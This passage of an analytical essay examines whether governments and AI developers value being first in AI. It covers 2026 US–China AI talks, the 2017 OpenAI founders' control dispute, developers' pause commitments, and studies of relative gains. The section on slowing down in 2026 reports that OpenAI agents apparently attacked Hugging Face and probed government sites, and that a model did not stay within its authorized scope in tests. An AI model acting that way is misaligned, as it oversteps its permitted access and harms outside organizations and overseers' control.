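If he is right, China gave up speed in AI to depend less on the United States. That choice is sensible if the government expects a long competition or fears that Washington will cut it off, but strange if it expects whoever builds the first superintelligence to take everything within a few years. The choice doesn't settle which of these the government expects, because Chinese companies could have rented better chips abroad, which is presumably why the Commerce Department acted in November, and the government may distrust American hardware too much to use it in its most important projects. Domestic chips would also support a race later. China has the people for one, since Segal estimates that it trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers.

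Export controls have probably made the evidence harder to interpret. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expected more American curbs and thought they would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. When a government builds its own chips because a rival cut off its supply, officials in Washington may see the factories as proof that it wants to overtake the United States. The security dilemma can produce this misunderstanding even if neither side cares about rank.

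### Talking about risk while competing

Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. The talks would cover the risks of powerful new models and the tensions of competing over them.

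Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. A leader that becomes less sure of staying ahead does have more reason to come to terms, as Bostrom and colleagues argued about insurance between rivals. But this explanation is also flattering to the people who gave it, and Washington could equally have wanted the talks because it worried about accidents.

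Xi visited Washington in late September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the United States and China had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, and that the White House said both preferred the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

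They met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that Xi asked both countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It also reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new American chip rules.

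In his speech to the APEC summit, Trump vowed to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). The Daily Jagran reports that he also said the United States was proud to be the world leader in superintelligence and that Americans had invented it. But back in Washington the next day, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", saying the technology might be "too super". He did not say what the guardrails would be, when they would start or how they would apply to each country.

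Pride is the most openly positional word in these statements, because someone can want to keep a lead out of fear or for profit without enjoying the lead itself. But heads of government boast at summits about many things they would not give up much to keep, so the remark shows a preference for rank without showing how strong it is.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of what the two leaders had agreed. He said humans would always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and no major military operation would begin without a human involved. This extends a November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent said the new agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He also said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

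That combination is consistent even for a state that cares only about winning. Suppose two evenly matched states each value winning at 1, losing at 0 and ruin at −1. If guardrails cut the chance of ruin from 10% to 5% and leave the odds of winning even, the contest's expected value to each state rises from 0.35 to 0.425. This gain doesn't depend on how a state values parity, because parity isn't a possible outcome of the contest, so even a state that would refuse any share of a jointly controlled AI should still sign an agreement on guardrails.

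A front-runner should be more careful about rules that also affect who wins. Suppose it has a 70% chance of winning, which makes the contest worth 0.53 to it at the old level of danger. A global rule that halves the danger but slows the front-runner, cutting its chance of winning to 60%, would make the contest worth 0.52. The front-runner would narrowly reject that rule, but would accept it if its chance of winning stayed at 62% or higher. Trump's support for guardrails between two countries and his opposition to global regulation could follow from this calculation or from a dislike of international bodies.

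The agreements so far are a poor test of whether either government would accept verified parity. Both sides can promise to keep a human in the chain of command while barely affecting their position, and neither can easily check that the other has kept the promise without learning how it plans to fight. Limits on the largest training runs, with inspections, would be a better test. They would restrict the country with more computing power the most, so an American government that accepted them would give up some of its lead.

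## What AI developers say and do about being first

No government has said publicly what share of a jointly controlled AI it would accept. The founders of OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, faced a similar question in 2017, when they tried and failed to agree on who would control a new company to build general AI. One of the founders, Elon Musk, later sued OpenAI and two of the others, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and the dispute has made public many of the founders' emails and private notes.

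OpenAI published a selection of emails in its own defence, and Musk's lawyers picked damaging lines from a co-founder's journal. The emails are still better evidence than the testimony, because the founders wrote them to one another years before anyone sued.

### Why the founders wanted to compete

Altman, who worked at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, proposed the lab to Musk in May 2015. In a court pleading, OpenAI (2025) quotes him as wanting to create "the first general AI" and use it for individual empowerment. That July the two had dinner with Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who became the other leading founders. The four mainly discussed whether a new project could catch up with DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google, and stay competitive with it.

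OpenAI's founders wanted to compete partly because they feared what would happen if DeepMind won. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* quotes Musk as writing that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In another 2016 email, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that no single company or person should control AI and that this was why they had created OpenAI. Brockman told a fact-checker for *Wired* that many agents of about equal ability could keep a bad actor in check. Defensive realists make much the same argument for a balance of power among states.

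In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that OpenAI needed the best AI results every year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought that with enough money they could set the conditions under which general AI first appeared. Wanting a balance of power gives a developer reason to catch up with the leader, but not to pull far ahead. People who trust themselves more than their rivals can still want both a balance and a lead, because they fear anyone else's sole control and see their own lead as protection against it. This belief differs from enjoying first place, but it can make a developer race just as hard.

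### What each founder asked for

In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit funded by donations. Its work on a program that played the video game Dota 2 had persuaded the founders that general AI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power. All four agreed to set up a for-profit company but disagreed about who would own and run it.

Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's liaison with OpenAI, wrote down what Brockman and Sutskever told her in late August. OpenAI (2024) published messages from September that set out Musk's terms. The positions were roughly these:

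| | Ownership | Control at first | Control later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Musk** | 50–60% for himself | Four board seats to his co-founders' three, and the post of chief executive | About a quarter of the votes on a larger board |
| **Brockman and Sutskever** | Brockman leaned toward an equal split | Nearly full control for Musk if he gave the company 5 to 10 hours a week, with an override for extreme cases | A guarantee, after two or three years, that no one person would have absolute control |

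Some entries in the second row are Zilis's guesses at what would satisfy the two men. She thought they would accept stakes of somewhat more than a tenth of Musk's, which would have meant a little over 5% or 6% each. Altman's position is less well documented. He testified in 2026 that Musk's insistence on complete control had made him "extremely uncomfortable" and that Musk's proposed equity split undervalued Brockman's and Sutskever's work, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

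Both proposals let Musk run the company at first and spread power more widely later. They differed over whether the later stage was guaranteed or only promised. Musk named 25% of the votes as the least he would be comfortable with, which someone with a winner-take-all preference would be unlikely to do.

In his email of September 13, Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold three seats. More directors would join with new investors until the board had 12 members, or more probably 16. A director could join or leave only if all but one of the existing directors agreed.

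| Directors on the board | Musk's four seats | The co-founders' three seats | Votes needed to add a director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 43% | 6 |
| 8 | 50% | 38% | 7 |
| 12 | 33% | 25% | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 19% | 15 |

One new director would have ended Musk's majority. But any two directors could block a candidate, and Musk would have appointed four. If his appointees voted as he wished, he could have kept his majority indefinitely. The co-founders could also block candidates, but this would only have kept the board small and left Musk with his majority.

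Musk may not have intended this. He wrote that he was "super tired", that boards of sensible people almost never split over a single vote, and that the founders should probably lose if everyone else on the board opposed them. He added that his initial control would "change quickly", and his co-founders had to decide whether to rely on that.

### How the talks broke down

A week later, on September 20, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that it was very important to him. They feared that, whatever he intended now, he would choose to keep it once the company made real progress. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, could create an "AGI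 dictatorship", and they thought it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could do the same.

Musk had apparently told his co-founders that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They replied that this power would fade, because the company would matter more than any individual once it was on track to general AI. This is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe between states, since Musk would have to keep his promise just when his co-founders had the least power to enforce it.

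Suppose Musk's OpenAI co-founders valued a well-funded company with shared control at 1, permanent control by Musk at 0 and an underfunded nonprofit at 0.4. They should have accepted Musk's terms only if they thought he was more than 40% likely to give up control. A binding guarantee would have removed the doubt, and Musk would have given up little by signing one if he meant to share control anyway. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract to that effect. This testimony, which Altman gave as a defendant, is the best evidence that Musk wanted to keep the option of permanent control, if it is accurate.

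Musk replied within minutes. He called the email "the final straw", told them to start their own company or keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

At the trial Musk gave a different account, arguing that initial control made sense if he was providing almost all the money, and that he would have lost it as more investors arrived (Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*). In Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), he says that his co-founders went back on what they had agreed and really wanted as much of the company as possible for themselves. OpenAI concedes that they had come close to accepting his terms.

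### Money, fear and rank in the negotiation

Musk had a financial motive for wanting a majority of the equity. OpenAI says he told his co-founders that he needed $80 billion to build a self-sustaining city on Mars. Money doesn't explain why he also wanted most of the votes. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says he wanted full control because he had been burned by not having it in the past. Altman testified that when the co-founders asked what would happen to Musk's control after his death, Musk said that perhaps he should pass it to his children. If he had wanted control only to keep the technology out of the wrong hands, he would presumably have had a better plan for succession.

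The clearest sign of a concern for rank is the argument over the title of chief executive, which only one person can hold. According to Sutskever and Brockman, Musk said that he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know he was in charge. They also complained that Altman seemed to want the title and that his reasons kept changing. Both men may have had practical reasons for wanting it, since investors and recruits like to know who makes the decisions.

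Brockman and Sutskever seem to have cared least about personal rank. They wrote that they would give up equity and personal control, and make themselves easy to fire, to work with Musk. They would accept a junior place in the project as long as nobody, including Musk, could permanently dominate it. This suggests that they valued parity highly.

But Brockman was also thinking about money. Fortune (2026) reports that in September 2017 he wrote in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In "Honest Thoughts", he and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had made them accept Musk's control too readily, because they thought their equity was good enough. Either fear of a dictatorship or interest in money could have led them to reject Musk's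 terms, so the rejection doesn't show which mattered more. By May 2026 Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

Brockman's notes from November rank the options. He and Sutskever preferred a for-profit company with a suitable control structure, then a well-funded nonprofit, then quitting to start something new. They also preferred the nonprofit to joining Tesla, which Musk had begun to suggest. The nonprofit offered no equity, so they were willing to give up some money to avoid working under Musk's control.

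In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, and that without dramatic action everyone except Google would become irrelevant. He saw the prize as winner-take-all. Brockman replied that OpenAI should tell people it wasn't willing to destroy the world in a close race. He called this a "better red than dead" outlook, reversing the Cold War slogan "better dead than red", and wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." In the terms used earlier, he set D, the value of ruin, well below the value of losing.

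Musk left the board in February. OpenAI says he told the others that Google needed a serious competitor and that he would build one himself, though he would support them in finding their own path. This support is weak evidence that he wasn't set on being first, because he also put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant at zero unless it changed dramatically. He later turned down equity in OpenAI's new for-profit arm, perhaps because he wouldn't take money without control, or perhaps only because he expected the equity to be worthless.

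### What the lawsuit added

Musk founded xAI, a competitor, in 2023 and sued OpenAI the next year, accusing Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. In May 2026 a jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, 2026). Musk said that the court had never ruled on the merits and that he would appeal (Free Press Journal, *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*). Because the verdict was about timing, it doesn't settle whose account of 2017 is right.

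In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk asked for the removal of Altman and Brockman and for more than $100 billion in damages, to go to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. He may have been acting on principle, or he may have resented a rival's success. Altman told the jury that he thought Musk was jealous. But Musk's company xAI stood to gain if the suit weakened OpenAI, so profit could also explain it. The suit would show that Musk wanted to bring a rival down for its own sake only if it targeted gains that did his own business no harm.

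### Promises that depend on where rivals stand

After Musk left, OpenAI addressed some of the founders' worries with a public promise in its Charter (2018). If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building general AI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI still cited the Charter as a statement of its mission in its April 2025 pleading.

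OpenAI's Charter promises that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Keeping this promise would mean accepting second place, which no one with a winner-take-all preference would do willingly. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. The Charter's example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years, is also least useful in a close race. If OpenAI and a rival each had a 60% chance, both would meet the condition, and it would be unclear which should help the other.

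The Charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence what general AI does to society. The company therefore described its lead as a way to gain that influence, and promised to give up the lead if someone else could serve the same purpose. OpenAI would have to act on this promise only if it acknowledged that a rival was both ahead and trustworthy.

Under later commitments, a rival's progress is a reason for less restraint. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

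Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

A developer that doesn't care about rank could still have reason to set such conditions. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous system, a careful company that stops removes little of the danger and loses its influence over what happens next. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes this situation, in which waiting doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. But every developer can make the same argument. If each paused only when it had a significant lead, at most one would ever pause, and in a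 close race none would. Armstrong and colleagues found that when rivals know one another's capabilities, close races are the most dangerous.

Anthropic's condition is still compatible with valuing a lead for the safety work it allows, which is how Aschenbrenner recommended the United States use its lead. A company that wanted first place for its own sake would have little reason to promise to slow down once it had a large lead. How much the promise is worth depends on what counts as a "significant" lead and whether Anthropic would ever judge that it had one.

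### Claims that a lead compounds

Anthropic had given investors a more commercial reason to care about being ahead, TechCrunch reported in April 2023. In a funding pitch, the company predicted that whoever trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. If that were true, the market would be close to winner-take-all, and a modest lead would be worth a great deal to a company that cared only about money.

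A funding pitch is a poor guide to what a company believes. Investors pay more for a share of a likely monopoly than for a share of a crowded market, so even founders who doubt that a lead would last have reason to say it would. A company that believes its own AI will be safer can also use the claim to argue that funding it is ethically urgent. The claim could therefore come from greed, conscience or salesmanship, and none of these requires wanting to be first for its own sake.

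Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said on the *Access* podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence arrived in three years and Meta had planned for five, he said, the company would be out of position for what he considered the most important technology in history.

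The extra spending works as insurance against being late. Suppose it totals $200 billion and the chance that advanced AI arrives early is 10%. The spending is worth it if being late would cost Meta more than $2 trillion. At a 50% chance, the loss would only have to exceed $400 billion. Someone who accepts such numbers has a reason to overspend even if they don't care whether Meta is first, as long as it isn't late. Zuckerberg was also speaking publicly while shareholders worried about his spending, and citing a large risk of loss is a convenient way to answer them.

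In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by scaling up quickly and limiting its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use the advantage to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries that supported it. He hoped its adversaries would eventually stop competing in exchange for those benefits.

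Amodei offers the coalition's adversaries a share of AI's output but no share of control over it. This might satisfy a government that mainly wants growth and medicine. A government that cares about its position relative to the coalition might still refuse if its share was small. One that fears for its safety would notice that the coalition would gain military superiority before it had to share anything, so the offer has the same commitment problem as Musk's plan to share control of his board.

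The proposal also suits Amodei's company, since it justifies rapid scaling as a service to democracy, though that doesn't make it insincere. Someone who believed in it would be satisfied if a company from any trustworthy democracy led, whereas someone who wanted Anthropic to be first would mind losing to an American competitor as much as to a Chinese one. Amodei argues in the essay only for a lead over autocracies, so it doesn't show which view he holds.

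### Slowing down in 2026

Pauses are better evidence than statements like these, because a developer that stops work while its rivals continue gives up some of its position. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

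A two-week pause uses up about a thirteenth of a six-month lead, so a company that far ahead could accept it even if it cared only about winning, while a company level with its rivals would fall behind. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks at about the same time, so OpenAI probably lost less ground than if it had paused alone.

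In September OpenAI announced a broader pause and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

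A company that withholds a finished model loses sales but can still use the model for research. Pausing training delays the next model, which is a bigger setback for a developer that wants to be first to general AI. OpenAI's open-ended September pause is therefore stronger evidence against a winner-take-all preference than shelving a release, provided that the company kept to the pause while its rivals went on training.

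OpenAI's pauses aren't conclusive, because even a party that cares only about winning should stop if it expects to lose control of its own system. A company also has a financial reason to stop, since it risks lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of its customers if its agents break into other organizations' computers. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The pauses followed failures in its own systems, so they are weak evidence of whether it would stop a well-behaved system only because a race had become too fast.

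Amodei called for that second kind of restraint on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted that Amodei was right.

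Anthropic acted alone on outside evaluation, the step that least weakens its position. Outside evaluators may slow a company a little, but a company that slowed its own research would fall behind. Anthropic's choice fits a trust dilemma, in which each company would slow down if it were sure the others would. It also fits a company that wants to look responsible without giving up its place. In Gan's model, the danger stays high even if one lab nearly stops its research, which gives a cautious company some excuse for not slowing down alone.

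A coordinated slowdown would also be easier for the leaders to accept, even if they cared about rank. If every developer slowed by the same proportion, the leaders would keep their places with less danger, while a company trying to catch up would stay behind for longer. Anthropic's and OpenAI's support for a coordinated slowdown is therefore weak evidence that either would accept being second.

Zuckerberg disagreed with them. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's delay of a model over safety and security concerns. He could have been protecting Meta's chance to catch up, or he may have thought that each company could judge its own risks. The delay shows that he will postpone a launch for safety when the decision is his, but not whether he would accept a limit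 that also locked in Meta's position relative to its competitors.

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement, unenforceable in court, that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

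None of these measures limits how fast companies develop AI or gives one company a say over another's AI. All five AI developers could therefore sign and still intend to win, just as two states that care only about winning should both want guardrails that make their contest safer. Nvidia sells chips to the competitors and doesn't need any particular one of them to come first. An auditor could still make a later, stricter agreement easier to reach if rivals trusted its reports, since each company would have less reason to suspect the others of racing in secret.

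## Polls, experiments and simulation games on relative gains

Governments and companies rarely face a direct choice between having more and having more than their rivals. Researchers can offer ordinary people that choice in a survey, or observe how players run a government in a simulation game.

### Income and rank

In *Is more always better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) asked about 250 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year and other people $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and other people $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their purchasing power to earn more than others.

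Under Grieco's function, where k is the weight on relative gains, the first world is worth 50 + 25k and the second is worth 100 − 100k, in thousands of dollars. The first is worth more when k is above 0.4, so the typical respondent's k was probably near 0.4. A party with a k of 0.4 that would have nothing without a deal would accept any stake above 22% in a shared AI.

The same choice can come from very different attitudes. Someone who minds being behind but gets nothing from being ahead would pick the first world if their k was above 0.5. At 0.5, their v, the value of parity, is 0.67, so they would prefer an equal share of an AI to an even lottery for sole control. Someone who enjoys being ahead but doesn't mind being behind would pick the first world only if their k was above 2. At 2, their v is 0.17, so they would strongly prefer the lottery. The first attitude explains the answers with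 a much smaller k, but the survey question can't rule out the second.

Concern for rank also depends on what people are comparing. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* quotes Solnick and Hemenway's finding that attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and vacation time the least. In a 2005 follow-up, they found that people made more positional choices about public goods than private ones, but that health and safety were among the least positional issues. A voter who sees AI as a national achievement may therefore want the best in the world, while one who sees it as a danger may only want it to be safe. But an armed country can become less safe when its rival becomes safer, which doesn't happen between neighborhoods.

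The survey asked public health students, not AI company leaders, to choose between hypothetical incomes. The results make it plausible that a founder or president cares somewhat about rank, because so many respondents did, but they don't show how much either would give up for higher rank.

### Trade with a rival

Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for Choice*, found that concern about relative gains in international politics varied with a person's beliefs, the opponent and the situation. Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, describe one of his experiments. He asked students at four American universities, and separately members of the public in Virginia, about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. Respondents were more likely to support it if the other country was Russia or Canada than if it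 was China or Japan.

Fear of attack doesn't explain this pattern well, since Japan was an American ally and Russia was not. China and Japan were stronger economic competitors than Russia, so respondents may have worried about losing economic rank or jobs. The experiment never varied the size of the gains, so it measures the effect of the partner but not of the gap.

According to the abstract of Rousseau's *Motivations for Choice*, some people preferred equal outcomes, while others cared about relative gains when they could win something and absolute gains when they could lose something. If officials think the same way, rivals may find it easier to agree on preventing an AI disaster than on dividing an AI's output.

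*The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (Mutz and Kim, 2017) reports a December 2013 experiment in which each member of a national sample of 2,350 Americans saw one of three versions of a trade policy. In the first, both countries gained jobs. In the second, the United States gained jobs and its partner lost them, and in the third the reverse happened. Support for the two versions in which the United States gained averaged 2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance. On average, Americans did not prefer that the other country lose jobs.

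Respondents valued American jobs far more than foreign ones. Only 22% supported a policy under which one American lost a job and 1,000 people abroad gained one. Such a preference doesn't require concern for rank, because a party with linear returns, which ignores its rival's payoff, would also refuse to give up one unit so that its rival could have a thousand.

People who scored above the median on social dominance orientation, a measure of how much someone values hierarchy over equality, did prefer the partner to lose. So did the half of the sample who had said in a survey two months earlier that trade helped jobs in one country and hurt them in the other. The two characteristics were almost unrelated, and each had its own effect when Mutz and Kim analyzed them together.

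The second group's result may come from a belief rather than a preference. The policy's benefit to the United States was the same in both versions, but respondents thought Americans gained less when the partner gained too. Someone who doubts that both countries can gain may oppose the partner's gain simply to protect American jobs.

Mutz and Kim use an Eastern European folk tale to illustrate a much stronger concern for rank. God offers a peasant named Vladimir any wish, on condition that his neighbor Ivan gets twice as much. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes. If each eye counts as one unit, this wish makes sense under Grieco's function when k is above 1. In the trade experiment, respondents didn't have to give up any American jobs to favor a policy that made the partner lose, so their answers show that some people have a k above zero but not how large it is.

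Yeung and Quek suspected that two motives had canceled each other out in that experiment. A policy that eliminates foreigners' jobs puts the United States further ahead, but it also harms people, which many respondents might dislike. Yeung and Quek separated the motives in an online experiment with 1,733 Americans in August 2018, during the trade war with China.

Half the respondents read about removing import limits, which would benefit both countries. Some of them also learned that the other country would gain significantly more. The other half read about imposing limits, which would help Americans and hurt foreigners, and some of them learned that the foreigners' losses would be significantly larger than the Americans' gains. The partner was either China or an unnamed "Country X". Average support, on a scale from 0 to 6, was:

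| Policy | Partner | Without the extra information | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits (the partner gains more) | China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 |
| Remove limits (the partner gains more) | Country X | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 |
| Impose limits (the partner loses more) | China | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 |
| Impose limits (the partner loses more) | Country X | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 |

The fall of 0.29 for Country X could be due to chance, but the other three falls are too large for that. People minded when China gained more than the United States, and nationalists minded most. But average support for the unequal deal stayed above the midpoint of the scale, so this resentment was mostly not strong enough to make people reject the deal.

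The last two rows contradict Grieco's function, in which a rival's larger loss would be an advantage. Fear of retaliation may explain some of this, and Yeung and Quek checked for it in respondents' written explanations. They attribute the results mainly to a reluctance to hurt other people, which they think applied even to China. This reluctance fits the more flexible formula that behavioral economists use, in which people give more weight to the other side's welfare when they are ahead.

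Suppose a party dislikes trailing its rival by a unit as much as losing a unit of its own, and when it leads, gives a fifth of its weight to its rival's payoff. With 100 units to divide, it values sole control at 80, parity at 50 and subordination at −100, which makes v 0.83. If the American government had these preferences, it would much rather share an AI than draw lots for sole control of it. But people who sympathize with Chinese workers may not sympathize with the Chinese government, and a contest over AI would be mostly between governments.

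One country's public is also not a reliable guide to another's. *How Much Is One American Worth?* (Mutz and Lee, 2020) reports two further trade experiments with representative samples of Americans and Canadians. According to Political Science Now's summary, Americans again gave almost equal support to policies that helped both countries and policies that helped only their own, while Canadians preferred policies that helped both.

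Voters don't negotiate trade agreements, but they can punish a president who signs one they dislike. These experiments are therefore better evidence of which deals a democratic government could defend at home than of what its leaders want. An American president who signed an unequal deal on AI could expect more opposition from voters if China got the larger share than if another country did. A company's managers face less of this pressure, since the public can't vote them out.

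### Asking the public about superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that 64% of Americans in the institute's polling thought nobody should develop superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated this. It also reports that about 60% of respondents supported the institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause, and that 43% in a YouGov poll that year were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. Two of the paper's authors work for the institute, so they have an interest in showing that its proposals are popular.

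These findings concern safety and don't address the main objection to a ban, which is that a rival might ignore it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that if the United States stopped alone it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced plans for artificial superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. A person could agree with this argument and still belong to the 64%, since even someone who cares only about winning has no reason to want a superintelligence that nobody can control.

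A pollster would learn more about rank by adding the rival to the question:

| Question | What a "yes" would show |
|---|---|
| Should developers wait until superintelligence is safe? | The person fears an unsafe system but may still want to win |
| Should the United States wait if inspectors can confirm that China is waiting too? | The person prefers mutual restraint to a race |
| Should the United States wait even if China doesn't? | The person fears adding to the danger more than falling behind |
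| Should the two countries share control equally, instead of drawing lots for sole control? | The person's v is above 0.5 |

Support would probably be lower on the third question than on the first. A poll that asked only the first question could find a large majority for caution, and many of the same people could be part of a large majority for staying ahead of China in a poll that asked only about that. So the 64% is good evidence that Americans want safe AI, but it doesn't show whether they would accept parity with China to get it.

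The fourth question is the most useful for a shared AI and the hardest to ask, because few people have thought about a lottery for control of the future. Their answers might depend heavily on how the pollster described losing. Even a clear answer from the American public would not show what the Chinese government wants, and Chinese citizens cannot change its policy through competitive national elections.

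### Playing at an AI race

In a simulation game, players at least have to make decisions that other players can exploit. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game that they helped design and ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually eight to twelve people played, in four teams representing the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covered about two years, the teams chose policies and research projects, some in secret. They were working toward "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

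The players knew more about AI than most people. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and at least 39 games included someone working in the field or training to join it. The groups included AI company staff, think tanks and university classes. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Of the 35 games played in person, 21 were in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China.

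In the games, companies almost always raced one another when all research was public. Governments also competed through companies in most games, by funding them or buying their services, and competed directly in a large minority. Company teams often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it in their own research. Facilitators nearly always gave a team about to deploy transformative AI the option of waiting, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

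Many games ended with more than one team reaching transformative AI on the last turn. Dice then decided whether each system was safe. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it, and a few games included nuclear strikes. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games. When they did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one chose to cheat.

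Much of this followed from the game's rules. The online version gave each team its own victory conditions and included outcomes in which everyone lost. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum. They set out to simulate a race, and designed the game so that companies would outpace governments unless the governments acted early. Players who raced may therefore have been doing what their roles required, so their choices need not reflect their own preferences.

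The last turn probably encouraged recklessness too, because players, unlike real governments, would not have to live with the consequences of breaking an agreement. Players may also have wanted an exciting finish, and a team that waited for better safety research might have had nothing to do while the others rolled the dice.

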